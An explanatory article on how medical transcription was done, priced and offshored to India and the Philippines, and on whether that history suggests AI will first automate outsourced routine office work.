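# The rise and decline of offshore medical transcription, and what it suggests about AI and outsourced service jobs

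## How medical transcription was done and paid for

Medical transcription is the work of turning a clinician's recorded dictation into a written report. After examining a patient or finishing an operation, a doctor dictates an account into a telephone or recorder, and a transcriptionist, who may work in the same hospital, at home or on another continent, types the report. These reports include discharge summaries, operation notes, readings of scans, autopsy reports and referral letters. They go into the patient's permanent file, where other clinicians, insurers and regulators rely on them. From the 1990s, American hospitals sent some of this dictation to India, the Philippines and other lower-wage countries, and software later took over much of the typing. Because of this history, people cite transcription as a precedent when they argue about what AI will do to outsourced office work.

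### From dictation to signature

A medical report starts as a few minutes of speech. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that doctors dictated at two American health systems in 2016. The average dictation contained 507 words and lasted five minutes and 46 seconds, a rate of nearly 90 words a minute. The shortest took 21 seconds and the longest more than half an hour. Most American training programmes asked entering students to type at least 45 words a minute, according to *Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001), a careers article by an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A typist at that speed has to keep stopping the recording, usually with a foot pedal.

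Medical transcription involves much interpretation. Shniper explains that a medical transcriptionist cares more about what the speaker meant than a court reporter, who takes down exact words. The transcriptionist spells out abbreviations, formats the text for the type of report, and chooses between words that sound alike. Only the context shows whether a doctor meant "ilium", a bone in the hip, or "ileum", part of the small intestine. If the doctor seems to have misspoken a prescription, an experienced transcriptionist asks about it. When part of a recording is unintelligible, the transcriptionist usually leaves a marked gap. In one note from the sample that Zhou and colleagues studied, the transcriptionist had typed question marks in place of the word "material" in a sentence about whether the doctor had found any foreign material.

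A second person may then check the text. Kshetri and Dholakia (2010), in *Offshoring of High-Value Functions*, a case study of the trade between the United States and India, divide the process into raw transcription, proofreading and editing. The proofreader corrects spelling and grammar, and the editor looks for wrong medical terms and contradictory statements. Indian transcription companies had several grades of staff for this work, up to senior "super-proofers". Review in the United States was often lighter. Kivi (2008), in *How Well Do You Measure Up?*, an article in a trade magazine for medical records managers, reports that reviewers customarily checked 3 percent of reports, but checked all reports by new transcriptionists.

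The report then returns to the doctor, who reads, corrects and signs it. This could be the slowest step. In the sample of Zhou and colleagues, the transcriptionist's version came back a median of one hour and one minute after the dictation ended, and the doctor then took a median of more than 23 hours to sign it. Both health systems in the sample used software for the first draft. Typing from scratch would probably have taken longer, but still much less time than the doctor took to sign.

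Most signed reports now go into an electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read patient records and enter them, often through templates and menus. A medical coder then reads the record and assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes, mainly so the hospital can bill for the care.

Speech recognition can be used at two points in this sequence. In back-end speech recognition, the doctor dictates as before, software drafts the report from the recording, and a transcriptionist corrects the draft while listening to the audio. In front-end speech recognition, the text appears as the doctor speaks, and the doctor corrects it without a transcriptionist. Correcting software drafts is now the most common way for American transcriptionists to work, according to the August 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*.

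Medical transcriptionists need a good ear and a knowledge of medical terminology, anatomy, drug names and English grammar. Shniper describes one-year certificates and two-year degrees as the recommended preparation in the United States. Kshetri and Dholakia report that Indian recruits, most of whom already had a university degree, trained full-time for about six months and learned American medical jargon on the job. Training could not remove some obstacles. Kivi lists the doctor's accent and articulation, poor audio, and the names of streets and businesses in a town the transcriptionist does not know. Those local names would have been harder for someone typing in Hyderabad than for someone typing in Ohio.

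### Paying by the line

Hospitals tended to pay their own transcriptionists by the hour. Transcription companies mostly paid by the line, and charged their customers by the line too. The standard line has 65 characters, a number that Kivi traces to the IBM Selectric typewriter, which printed ten characters to the inch. American letter paper with one-inch margins leaves six and a half inches for text.

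The industry counted lines in at least four ways. A gross count treats every line with any text on it as a full line, so wider margins or a larger font raise the bill. A net count divides all the characters in the document, including spaces, by 65. A keystroke count adds extra for capitals, bold type and other formatting. Two trade bodies put forward the fourth method in 2008, which counts only characters that leave a visible mark on the page. The choice of method affects the price. By Kivi's conversion, a customer who pays 16 cents for a net line would pay the same total for the same document at about 0.3 cents per visible character, or 19 cents for 65 of them. Kivi preferred the visible-character count and had a stake in the matter, since he worked for a company in the industry and sat on the group that dealt with billing methods, but the confusion he describes was real.

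The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Veterans Health Administration's Acquisition of Medical Transcription Services* (2006) shows how inconsistently lines were defined, priced and counted. The Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, and in the 2004 fiscal year it bought about 197 million lines for about $30 million, or roughly 15 cents a line. The auditors read 78 of its contracts and found 12 definitions of a line, with rates from 11 to 27 cents. Only 22 of the 78 contracts counted the spaces between words. One company charged three hospitals three different rates for the same 80-character line, and the auditors found nothing in the contracts' requirements to justify such differences. They also checked invoices from three companies. One had overstated its line counts at four facilities by 34 to 70 percent, and another had added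 about 15 percent at one facility by billing for blank lines.

Two later public contracts were priced near the bottom of that range or just below it. The State of Michigan's *Change Notice No. 5* (2012) extends a 2007 agreement at 14 cents a line, with a line defined as 65 characters, including spaces. The State of Maine accepted a bid of 10.9 cents in its 2024 tender.

The person at the keyboard received less. Shniper cites a 1999 survey for the American transcriptionists' association in which workers on piece rates earned 7 to 9 cents a line, while independent contractors, who bore their own expenses, charged 12 to 13. Turning such a rate into a wage takes one multiplication:

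hourly earnings = lines finished per hour × line rate

As an illustration, someone who types 45 words a minute without pause, at the conventional five characters to a word, produces 13,500 characters an hour, or about 208 lines. At 8 cents a line, that earns $16.62. But nobody transcribes without pause. Ditto Transcripts, an American transcription company, assumes 5,000 lines in a 40-hour week when it compares costs for customers, which is 125 lines an hour. At that pace, 8 cents a line comes to $10.00 an hour. The official median wage for American transcriptionists in 1999 was $11.67 an hour, and a worker paid 8 cents a line would have needed to produce about 146 lines an hour to match it. These American figures are no guide to earnings in India or the Philippines.

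The worker also bore the cost of a difficult recording. In this example, a quarter of an hour spent on one mumbled passage cost the worker $2.50 in lost earnings and the company nothing in wages. A typical hospital report runs to about 50 lines. At Michigan's price it brought in $7.00, of which a transcriptionist paid 8 cents a line received $4.00. The remaining $3.00 had to cover checking, software, sales and profit. Typing was the largest single cost in this example, so a company had an obvious reason to look for cheaper typists.

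### Deadlines, accuracy scores and penalties

Customers also paid for fast turnaround. Turnaround time usually means the time from the end of the dictation to the return of the typed report for signature, but Kivi notes in *New Metrics Give Transcription a Jolt* that some hospitals also counted the time until the doctor signed the report or the final copy was delivered. Software records the time of each stage, but a hospital and its contractor with accurate logs could still disagree about whether a report was late if they used different end points.

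Kshetri and Dholakia report that Indian companies typically had to return reports within eight hours, or two hours for urgent ("stat") reports, and faced stiff penalties for missing the deadline. American contracts varied more. The table shows the most common contract terms in a 2008 survey of medical records departments, which Kivi reproduces. It compares them with the recommendations in *Turnaround Times for Common Document Types* (2018), from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the American professional body for transcription.

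| Type of report | Commonest contract term, 2008 | Recommended time, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent report | not listed | 1–2 hours |
| Radiology report | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| History and physical examination | 8 or 12 hours | 4–6 hours |
| Consultation | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Progress note | 24 hours | 2–4 hours |
| Operation report | 12 hours | 12–24 hours |
| Discharge summary | 24 hours | 24 hours |

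Both columns reflect custom more than medical need. AHDI based its recommendations on an informal survey of managers and generally left out document types with fewer than five answers. Kivi found that managers justified their deadlines either by habit or by what their doctors would tolerate. Not everyone met the deadlines. In the 2008 survey, 41 percent of respondents reported meeting the contracted deadline at least 95 percent of the time, and 15 percent reported meeting it less than 85 percent of the time.

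Accuracy terms were less strict than they look. Nearly every contract required "98 percent", but Kivi explains that this was a score with no fixed relation to the share of correct words. Under one common method, a reviewer deducts four points for a critical error, such as a wrong medical word or a mix-up of patients, 1.5 for a misspelling and half a point for a grammatical slip, then divides the total by the number of lines. One critical error in a 50-line report lowers that report's score to 92. But in a sample of 1,000 lines, or about 20 such reports, a score of 98 allows 20 points of deductions, which is five critical errors. A transcriptionist could therefore make a critical error in one report out of four and still meet the target, given no other mistakes. Kshetri and Dholakia quote a requirement of up to 99.8 percent for Indian work, but this figure comes from a news agency and is hard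 to interpret without the scoring method.

Penalties were price cuts. Some companies agreed to a sliding scale of deductions from the line rate when scores fell below the target. Michigan could halve the price of late or inaccurate work, but it paid the same 14-cent rate whether it asked for a report within 12 hours or 72.

### What let the work travel

Transcription is part of a larger trade, business process outsourcing (BPO), in which organisations contract out office work such as call handling, billing and claims. Outsourcing means using a contractor in any location, while offshoring means having the work done in another country, by either a contractor or a subsidiary. The Michigan contract was outsourcing without offshoring, because it required all typing to be done in the United States.

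Transcription did not have to be done near the doctor. The transcriptionist turned a sound file into a text file and never needed to see the patient or enter the building. By its own account, the Michigan contractor found a 24-hour turnaround nearly impossible in its early years, when its terms required someone to collect tapes from a psychiatric centre. After it moved to digital recorders and a website, the distance between doctor and typist no longer affected delivery. Each report was also a separate small job, so a company could divide a day's dictation among as many people as it had.

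Kshetri and Dholakia add that buyers could easily measure and verify quality, and that the work was codifiable, meaning that a company could reduce it to routine instructions. In principle, anyone with the recording can check the text against it, but the VA Office of Inspector General found that many hospitals did not independently verify even the number of lines on their invoices. In the same chapter, Kshetri and Dholakia also describe transcription as complex work that needs specialised knowledge, which partly conflicts with calling it codifiable. Each description fits part of the job, since typing a routine sentence follows rules but noticing that a dose makes no sense takes medical knowledge.

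The time difference also helped. India is nine and a half to thirteen and a half hours ahead of the mainland United States, depending on the place and the season. When a surgeon in New York finished dictating at six on a January evening, it was 4:30 in the morning in India. With an eight-hour turnaround, Indian staff could type much of the report in daylight and return it by two in the morning New York time, before the morning round. The time difference didn't help with urgent reports. A report dictated at noon in New York in January and due within two hours reached India at 10:30 at night, but Indian companies ran three shifts a day, so somebody was at work when it arrived.

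## How the work moved to India and the Philippines

American dictation began to reach Indian typists in the early 1990s. According to Kshetri and Dholakia, a group of Indian doctors living in the United States founded one of the first companies in 1992 to use cheaper labour abroad. HealthScribe opened in Bangalore the same year. Kshetri and Dholakia describe it as wholly owned by an American parent, but Kennedy's business-school case study *IT-Enabled Services (A)* (2003) describes it as a joint venture with an Indian technology group. Accounts of the early trade often differ on such points, and far more on numbers.

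Growth was uneven. *Silent revival* (2006), by the Indian market research firm ValueNotes, dates the first excitement to 1995–97, before most people had heard the term BPO. A slump followed around 2000, then a quieter recovery.

### Cheaper data links and lower pay

Offshoring saved money only if sending audio to India and getting documents back cost less than the savings on typing. The price of sending a billion bits from New York to Bombay fell by a factor of about ten thousand between 1976 and 1996, according to Kshetri and Dholakia, and the cost of exchanging audio files and reports between the two countries fell by another two-thirds from 1996 to 2000. Expensive Indian telephone lines and limited bandwidth still held companies back in those years, but new companies faced few other barriers. Equipping one transcriptionist cost an estimated $400 to $750, so a local investor could open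 a centre for 100 people with $40,000 to $75,000. The Indian government also exempted transcription centres from service tax, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Pay was the larger attraction. Kshetri and Dholakia put an Indian transcriptionist's pay at $2,000–3,000 a year and an American entrant's at $24,000–38,000, a gap of roughly twelve to one. Their text gives the Indian range for outsourcing staff in general, and only their table assigns it to transcriptionists. The range is at least plausible for them, because Indian call centres paid new staff about $230 a month in 2005, or $2,760 a year. The American range looks high for beginners, because the official American median for 1999, which includes people with long experience, comes to about $24,300 for a full-time year. A gap of about ten to one is therefore a safer estimate.

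Philippine pay was similar at first. *Results of the 2010 Survey of Information Technology-Business Process Outsourcing (IT-BPO) Services*, from the country's central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, put average annual pay in transcription and related work at $2,295 in 2004 and $5,206 in 2010.

Moving transcription to India saved a lot of money, but far less than the 90 percent implied by the ten-to-one gap in pay. Raman Kumar, the founder of the transcription company CBay Systems, told Business Today's *Prescription for transcription* (2008) that an Indian transcriptionist could take up to two years to become a third as efficient as an American. For years, companies like his also needed as many as 40 or 50 supervisors for every 100 Indian employees. If three Indians on $2,500 a year replaced one American, their pay would come to $7,500, and their share of supervisors on the same pay would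 add about $3,400. The total of $10,900 was a little less than half the American median. The full cost was higher, because the company also had to pay for training, premises and data links, and supervisors presumably earned more than the people they checked.

Kshetri and Dholakia calculate annual output at $148,500 per American transcriptionist and $11,000 per Indian one. That ratio, 13.5 to one, is wider than the gap in pay, so if it were right, offshoring would have saved nothing. The American figure is almost certainly wrong. They divided a trade estimate of the whole market, $15 billion, by an official count of 101,000 workers, and market estimates at the time ranged from $10 billion to $25 billion. MedQuist, the largest American transcription company, had revenue of $327 million in 2008 and about 5,000 transcriptionists, or about $65,000 per transcriptionist. CBay earned about $14,000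 per employee in the same year. The ratio between the two companies is less than five to one, and part of it reflects lower prices for Indian work rather than fewer lines typed.

Exchange rates could also narrow the saving, because American customers paid in dollars and Indian staff earned rupees. For The Record (2008), an American trade magazine, reported that analysts had begun to doubt whether India would remain a low-cost option as the rupee rose and the dollar fell.

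### Finding American customers

Hospitals were reluctant to send patients' records to strangers, even at low cost. Kumar recalled that prospective customers in the late 1990s either turned him away or took months to decide. Kshetri and Dholakia argue that Indian doctors in the United States helped overcome this reluctance by vouching for companies in India. There were about 50,000 such doctors in 2002, and Indians made up about 5 percent of the country's physicians. One family business in Hyderabad began when an elderly couple learned to use the internet to write to their son in America, and the correspondence led to transcription work.

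How much trade passed through these contacts is unclear. Kshetri and Dholakia cite an estimate that doctors of Indian origin in the United States could keep about 30,000 Indian transcriptionists busy, assuming each transcriptionist handles one or two doctors. Demand would reach that level only if every one of those doctors dictated and sent all the dictation to India. The entire Indian industry had about 10,000 transcriptionists in 2004. Personal contacts probably mattered most for a small company looking for its first customer. A large hospital system was more likely to buy from an American company, which then decided where to have the typing done.

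People in the business gave a different explanation for the growth. Nair (2007), then chief executive of Spheris India, the Indian arm of an American transcription company, wrote that the United States had more dictation than its transcriptionists could type. Kumar made the same argument, saying that the American workforce had shrunk from about 300,000 to under 100,000 in ten years. Kennedy also gives a figure of 300,000. But the official count was 102,000 jobs in 2000, so most of the apparent decline probably comes from comparing two different kinds of count. Employers may well have struggled to hire at the wages they offered. But Nair and Kumar both sold offshore transcription, and it was more comfortable to tell American customers about a labor shortage than about lower wages abroad.

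Customers became more willing to have transcription done offshore, even after a transcriptionist in Pakistan threatened in 2003 to publish patients' files. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2008, MedQuist told investors that it had expanded its offshore capacity over the previous three years as more customers asked for offshore work or allowed it.

### CBay and the subcontracting chain

Kumar launched CBay in Annapolis, Maryland, in 1998. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CBay Systems*, it began as an overflow service for dictation that customers' regular transcriptionists could not get through. Kshetri and Dholakia report that its Indian subsidiary looked for local entrepreneurs with managerial ability, who set up and financed typing centres, while CBay supplied the work. Most of its competitors employed their transcriptionists directly. By early 2006 CBay had more than 30 centres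 across India and 650 American customers, and it sent 95 percent of its projects to India.

One of these partners, Suyash in Nagpur, had worked with CBay since 2002. It was among the largest of the partner-run centres, yet it had only 156 employees at two sites (eHealth, *Indian medical transcription provider acquired by CBay Systems*, 2007). CBay agreed to pay $775,000 in cash and shares for three-quarters of the business, valuing the whole at about $1 million. The local owner had carried the cost and risk of starting the centre, and CBay had five years to see how it performed before buying it.

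CBay's revenue grew from about $15 million in 2002 to $50 million in 2005 and $70 million in 2008. The company had about 4,500 staff in early 2006 and planned to have 10,000 by 2008, but that year Business Today put the number at about 5,000 and Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported 5,500 in India. Kumar said CBay had trained about 10,000 people and employed about half of them, so the rest had either left or never been hired.

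Company figures from the boom may be unreliable. Kshetri and Dholakia repeat a newspaper report that CBay handled a million documents a day in 2006. That would be more than 220 a day for each member of staff, while a transcriptionist producing 1,000 lines a day would finish about 20 typical hospital reports. CBay would also have earned only about 14 cents a document, roughly the price of a single line.

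The industry had two layers of smaller companies below CBay and its large competitors. ValueNotes estimated that the large companies, which included Spheris, Spryance, Acusis and Heartland, earned almost 70 percent of India's medical transcription revenue. Mid-sized companies, with fewer than 500 employees, mostly worked as their franchisees or suppliers and did little marketing in the United States. Many small companies, with fewer than 50 employees, took work from both groups. Their income was unreliable, and the smallest had no customers of their own to turn to when orders fell. A recording could therefore pass from a hospital to an American company, then to its Indian unit, a franchisee and a subcontractor before anyone transcribed it.

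In 2008 CBay bought a controlling interest in MedQuist from the Dutch electronics company Philips, a deal that Business Today valued at $285 million. MedQuist had almost five times CBay's revenue. Kumar planned to raise MedQuist's profits by moving work to CBay's cheaper staff, and some of the work did move. MedQuist's *Form 10-K* for 2010 reported that the share of the company's volume produced offshore rose from 28 percent in late 2008 to 34 percent two years later, with CBay as its main offshore supplier. Over the same two years, the share of its work that passed through speech recognition rose from 39 to 76 percent. MedQuist told investors that these two ways of cutting costs were lowering average prices in the industry.

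### What the estimates add up to

No official body counted Indian transcriptionists during the boom. The first table gives the estimates that Kshetri and Dholakia collected from trade groups, consultants and the press. A dash means they give no figure for that year.

| Year | India: revenue | India: companies | India: transcriptionists | Philippines: revenue | Philippines: companies | Philippines: transcriptionists |
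|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $32m | – | 3,800 (with claims staff) | – | – | – |
| 1999 | $70m | – | 6,100 | – | – | – |
| 2002 | – | 254 | – | – | – | – |
| 2003 | $80m | – | – | – | 16 | – |
| 2004 | $110m | 300 | 10,000 | – | 20–22 | – |
| 2005 | – | – | – | $7m | – | 1,200 |
| 2006 | $195m | – | 18,000 | – | 40 | – |
| 2007 | – | – | 20,000 | – | – | – |
| 2008 | $2.6bn (forecast) | – | 160,000 (forecast, with claims staff) | $110m (forecast) | – | 10,000 |

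The 1998 figure for India comes from NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, and includes people who processed insurance claims, so growth from 1998 was somewhat faster than the table suggests. The slump shows in the revenue column, which barely rises between 1999 and 2003. The estimates for 2004 and 2006 both come to about $11,000 of revenue per transcriptionist, so they are at least consistent with each other.

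Transcription was always a small part of outsourcing. India's outsourcing industry employed about 1.6 million people in 2007, according to another estimate in the same chapter, and the 20,000 transcriptionists were little more than 1 percent of them.

The Philippines entered later and has better records. In the second table, the central bank's figures come from its own survey, and the other counts come from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2011/2012 Industry Profile* (2014) and *2013/2014 Industry Profile* (2016). CEIC's *Philippines Information Technology Business Process Outsourcing Survey*, a commercial database, continues the central bank's revenue figures.

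| Year | Central bank: workers | Central bank: revenue | Statistics office: workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 901 | $4m | – |
| 2005 | 1,785 | $8m | – |
| 2006 | 4,956 | $20m | – |
| 2007 | 6,621 | $33m | – |
| 2008 | 4,321 | $34m | – |
| 2009 | 7,060 | $57m | – |
| 2010 | 9,131 | $84m | – |
| 2012 | – | $198m | 1,665 |
| 2013 | – | $423m | – |
| 2014 | – | – | 2,193 |

The two official counts measure different things. The central bank's count is too broad because it included legal transcription, data entry and document scanning. Only 26 of the 76 companies on the bank's list supplied data in 2010, and it estimated figures for many of the rest. The statistics office counted medical transcription alone, but only at establishments with 20 or more workers, so it missed small offices and people working alone at home. Neither the apparent boom to 2010 nor the much lower figure for 2012 is reliable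 on its own.

The $423 million in revenue that the central bank reported for 2013 cannot have come mainly from medical transcription. In 2010, the bank's category that includes transcription earned about $9,200 per worker. At that rate, $423 million would have required about 46,000 people, but the statistics office counted 2,193 medical transcription workers a year later. The jump in revenue more likely came from other work in the category, or from a change in which companies the bank placed there.

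The trade and official figures for the Philippines are close for 2005 but far apart by 2008. That year the trade association put the workforce at 10,000 and expected revenue of $110 million, while the central bank found 4,321 workers and $34 million, despite its wider definition. If the Indian trade estimates were inflated to the same degree, the Indian workforce was well below 20,000, but there is no official Indian count to check them against.

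### Why estimates of the offshore share conflict

Kshetri and Dholakia report widely varying estimates of how much American transcription went abroad. The American transcriptionists' association estimated that 4–5 percent of the country's transcription took place offshore, while other sources put the share at 8–10 percent in 2004. An Indian newspaper reported that about 47 percent of American hospitals outsourced transcription to India in 2006.

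The highest figure is probably a mistake. Elsewhere in the chapter, Kshetri and Dholakia say that hospitals and clinics outsourced 47 percent of American transcription, much of it to companies in the United States. Someone seems to have misread "outsourced" as "sent to India". Even if the newspaper was right, its figure counts hospitals rather than lines of transcription, so a hospital that sent only its weekend overflow to Bangalore would count in full.

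The remaining spread comes more from what the estimators counted. ValueNotes put India's transcription revenue at $195 million in 2006 and the American market at $12 billion, which gives India 1.6 percent by value. By headcount, the 18,000 transcription staff it estimated for India were about 15 percent of a combined workforce with roughly 100,000 Americans. If each Indian produced a third as much as an American, as Kumar suggested of people with up to two years' experience, India's share of the output falls to between 5 and 6 percent. This rough calculation is close to the American association's estimate. Depending on the measure used, the same set of figures can support shares that differ almost tenfold.

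Subcontracting can also lead to double counting. When three companies handle the same report, each may include it in its revenue, and both CBay and a partner could count the partner's staff. Some estimates also covered other services. For 2003, one estimate of trade between the United States and India in transcription and billing was $340 million, while the estimate for Indian transcription alone was $80 million.

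### The forecasts

NASSCOM expected India to have 160,000 jobs in transcription and claims processing by 2008. Reaching that number from 3,800 in 1998 required growth of about 45 percent a year. The estimate of 20,000 transcriptionists in 2007 implies about 20 percent a year. That estimate leaves out claims processors, but unless they outnumbered transcriptionists seven to one, the forecast was far too high. In 2008 Kumar was still saying that the Indian industry needed at least 25,000 people. A revenue forecast from 2000 was also far too high, predicting $2.6 billion by 2008, more than 13 times what ValueNotes estimated for 2006.

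The US Bureau of Labor Statistics was also wrong when it predicted that demand for transcriptionists would grow by 51 percent by 2008. Kshetri and Dholakia cite official figures of 102,000 jobs in 2000 and 101,000 in a source from 2005, before the long fall in American transcription employment. Trade estimates put growth in the American market even higher, at 21–35 percent a year from 2002 to 2012. Even the lower rate would have made the market almost seven times as large in a decade.

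These forecasts seem to be based on the assumption that more medical care would mean more dictation, and more dictation would mean more typists. The Indian forecasts also predicted that India's share of the work would rise. It did, at least at the largest companies, but this did not produce the expected number of jobs.

In 2006, ValueNotes made a more modest forecast of 52,000 Indian staff and $647 million in revenue by 2010. The firm knew that software could prove the forecast wrong, and its full report, *The US Medical Transcription Industry*, includes a section on the threat from voice recognition. No count of Indian staff for 2010 exists to test the forecast.

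### After the boom

Neither country has a published count of medical transcriptionists that runs from the boom to the present. In India, the Reserve Bank's *Survey on Computer Software & Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* covers outsourcing exports in general, and the most useful evidence on transcription comes from companies.

Company figures show that offshore work was still growing after 2008. In 2010 CBay and MedQuist bought the bankrupt Spheris for $116.3 million, including its Indian company. Business Standard's *CBaySystems buys Spheris for Rs 525 cr* reported that India contributed almost 30 percent of CBay's revenue and that CBay expected this to reach 50 percent. The combined business later took the name M*Modal. MModal (2012) told investors that the offshore share of its transcription rose from 41 percent in early 2011 to 48 percent a year later.

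The offshore share can rise while total output falls, so the number of lines matters more for jobs. M*Modal billed about 875 million lines in the first quarter of 2011 and 907 million in the first quarter of 2012, excluding an acquired software business. If the offshore shares apply to all of these lines, the number produced abroad rose by a fifth in one year, from about 360 million to 435 million. The number of workers may not have grown as fast, because three-quarters of the company's transcription by then involved correcting software drafts. M*Modal may also have taken work from other companies. Still, offshore transcription had not collapsed by 2012, at least four years after the boom forecasts failed.

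Later company figures are harder to use. BioSpectrum India says Aquity Solutions, a transcription company with offices in 14 Indian cities, has more than 8,000 production staff, but this total combines Americans with workers elsewhere. These figures show that a sizeable offshore business survived, but not how large it was.

Philippine statistics on medical transcription become less detailed in the same period. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2017 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry (ASPBI)* still listed transcription as a separate category, which received 1 million of the 9.3 billion pesos in government subsidies to outsourcing. The highlights of the *2021 ASPBI* (2023) describe an industry of 849,058 workers and do not list transcription among its largest categories.

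The industry also describes itself differently now. Computerwoche's *Fast tracking growth in healthcare outsourcing* quotes a Philippine official who said that many of the country's 150 or more healthcare outsourcing companies had started with transcription and then added services such as medical coding. IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing association, now puts healthcare outsourcing at 200,000 full-time jobs and $4.5 billion in revenue. Its list of established services includes billing, claims, coding and call handling, but not transcription. Some of the 200,000 jobs are probably still in transcription, but the list doesn't show how many.

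## The view that offshore routine work is the first to be automated

Some writers see transcription as a warning that a machine will soon be able to do any job a company can send abroad. Elias (2026) opens *Growth Without Work*, an essay on the human cost of AI published by the news site Rest of World, with a surgeon in Boston who dictates before bed and wakes to "flawless notes typed in Bengaluru". The notes contained errors, and the Indian trade was then still small and about to enter a slump. But Elias is right that India was the centre of the offshore trade. Kshetri and Dholakia cite an estimate that India had 78 percent of the offshore transcription market in 2006.

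Deena Mousa, who directs grants on AI, health and economic growth at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes this argument most fully in *AI could keep poor countries poor* (2026). She argues that companies can send work abroad when they can specify it, handle it digitally and check the result, and that these same features make the work easier for machines. In her account, once machines do the work cheaply, customers no longer need cheap labour, and countries that grew by selling that labour lose a way to become richer.

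### Why the same work suits both

Transcription fits the first two steps well. Before a hospital could outsource its dictation, it had to write down the format of each report, the deadline and how errors would be scored, and a software developer needs much the same instructions. Transcribers received audio and returned text, so a program could take over their work without the hospital having to reorganize everything else. Developers could also use each finished report, matched with its recording, to train speech recognition. The hospital could score a program the same way it scored a typist in Hyderabad, by counting mistakes.

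Offshoring also tends to narrow jobs. According to a commentary on AI and employment from the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, jobs are bundles of tasks, and automation takes over tasks before whole occupations. A hospital secretary who types reports, answers the telephone and books appointments therefore has some protection. A transcriptionist in Bangalore who types all day has less, because the outsourcing contract has already separated the typing from the other tasks.

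Still, work that can be sent abroad only partly overlaps with work that machines can do. Offshoring strictly requires only that the material can be sent back and forth electronically, and difficult work can meet that condition. Kshetri and Dholakia list radiology and software development among the more valuable services that companies send abroad. They also put the full cost of employing a chip design engineer, whose work is not routine, at $300,000 a year in the United States and $30,000 in India. Cash machines, on the other hand, took over work that banks could not have sent overseas. The argument is therefore much stronger for routine offshore work than for offshore work in general, and transcription was only partly routine.

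### Typing first, editing last

Kshetri and Dholakia allowed for this mixture in a forecast they published in 2010, drawing on sources from 2002 and 2003. They expected software to take over the three stages of transcription at different speeds:

| Stage | Work | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcription | Turning the recording into text | Automation likely as speech recognition improves |
| Proofreading | Correcting spelling and grammar | Partial automation as checking software improves |
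| Editing | Finding wrong medical terms and inconsistencies | Likely to go on needing skilled labour |

They explained the order by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces labour with equipment when their relative prices change. They judged it highest for raw transcription and lowest for editing. They expected India and the Philippines to lose some of their advantage in cheap labour as typing needed less of it, and to have to automate more themselves and train people to a higher level.

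The predicted order was broadly right, since correcting software drafts has become the usual form of the job in the United States. But the forecast was about stages of work, though it is easily mistaken for one about countries. A high elasticity means that the choice between people and software depends heavily on their relative price, so a company should switch to software earlier where typists are expensive than where they are cheap. On this reasoning, the American typist loses work to software before an Indian typist doing the same task.

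Kshetri and Dholakia did not think automation would shrink the Indian trade soon. In the same conclusion, they predict further growth in India's transcription exports, because India's productivity lagged America's by much less in transcription than in research. They don't say when software would outweigh that advantage, so their predictions of automation and export growth are compatible but hard to test together.

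### How low wages delay the machine

A rough calculation shows how much wages could matter. The pay ranges in Kshetri and Dholakia have midpoints of $31,000 a year for an American transcriptionist and $2,500 for an Indian one. Suppose software halves the labour that each report needs, and costs $5,000 a year for each worker who uses it. That price is invented, and so is the assumption that the saving is exactly half. The software pays for itself when

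share of labour saved × yearly pay > yearly cost of software

With these numbers, it pays wherever a worker earns more than $10,000 a year.

| Who does the work | Yearly labour cost | Saving if labour halves | Gain after $5,000 for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American | $31,000 | $15,500 | $10,500 |
| One Indian | $2,500 | $1,250 | –$3,750 |
| Three Indians and their supervisors, matching one American's output | $10,900 | $5,450 | $450 |

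The first two rows illustrate the argument that offshore work would be automated later. An American company would buy the software, but an Indian company wouldn't until the price fell below $1,250. Even at the lower official American median of about $24,300, the American company would save more than twice the cost of the software.

The third row, based on CBay's early recruits, matters if the seller charges by the amount of dictation rather than per user. The fair comparison is then between teams that do the same amount of work, and the software barely covers its cost in India too, provided it halves the supervision as well as the typing. As Indian staff became faster, the team would shrink and the software would no longer cover its cost. The delay therefore depends on labour being productive as well as cheap.

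Between late 2008 and 2010, MedQuist raised both the share of its work that went through speech recognition and the share that it produced offshore. This fits neither a simple race between software and cheap labour nor a long delay in adopting the software in India. One likely reason is that software costs a lot to develop but little to copy. Once a company has paid for a system to help its American staff, giving it to one more worker in India may cost far less than the average price per user, in which case the $5,000 in the table would be too high for the Indian rows.

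Mousa answers the cheap-labour objection by arguing that wages stay level or rise, while the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 10 to 50 a year. In the example above, the software has to become four times cheaper before replacing a single Indian worker saves money, which takes about seven months if the cost falls tenfold each year. This is the best answer to the objection, but it covers only the cost of running recent AI models. The costs of connecting a system to a hospital's records and having someone check its output don't fall nearly as fast, and transcription companies in the 2000s were buying a different technology.

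For some office tasks, automation may already be cheap enough to compete with Indian wages. The Star's *Code red for India's coders* (2026) describes Hunar.AI, a start-up in the Delhi suburb of Gurugram that sells voice agents to guide job applicants through almost every step of hiring. An Indian company would be unlikely to build such a product if it thought Indian wages were too low for automation to be worthwhile, though its customers may be elsewhere.

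Software can also hold down pay before it replaces anyone, because a customer who could automate has a reason to refuse a higher rate. Mousa gives the example of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, where posted hourly rates for translation fell by more than 20 percent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The timing fits her explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations.

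### Speed and privacy

Hospitals also care about how quickly they get reports, which weakens the case for a long delay in automation. In the second row of the table, software makes one Indian worker's output $3,750 a year more expensive. If that worker typed 1,000 lines a day for 250 days, the extra cost would be 1.5 cents a line, about a tenth of Michigan's 14-cent rate. Some hospitals might use the software anyway if they were willing to pay that much more for faster reports.

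Front-end speech recognition could produce a report much faster than the usual eight hours for one transcribed in India. Elias's surgeon would have the text before going to bed, so the time difference with India would no longer be an advantage.

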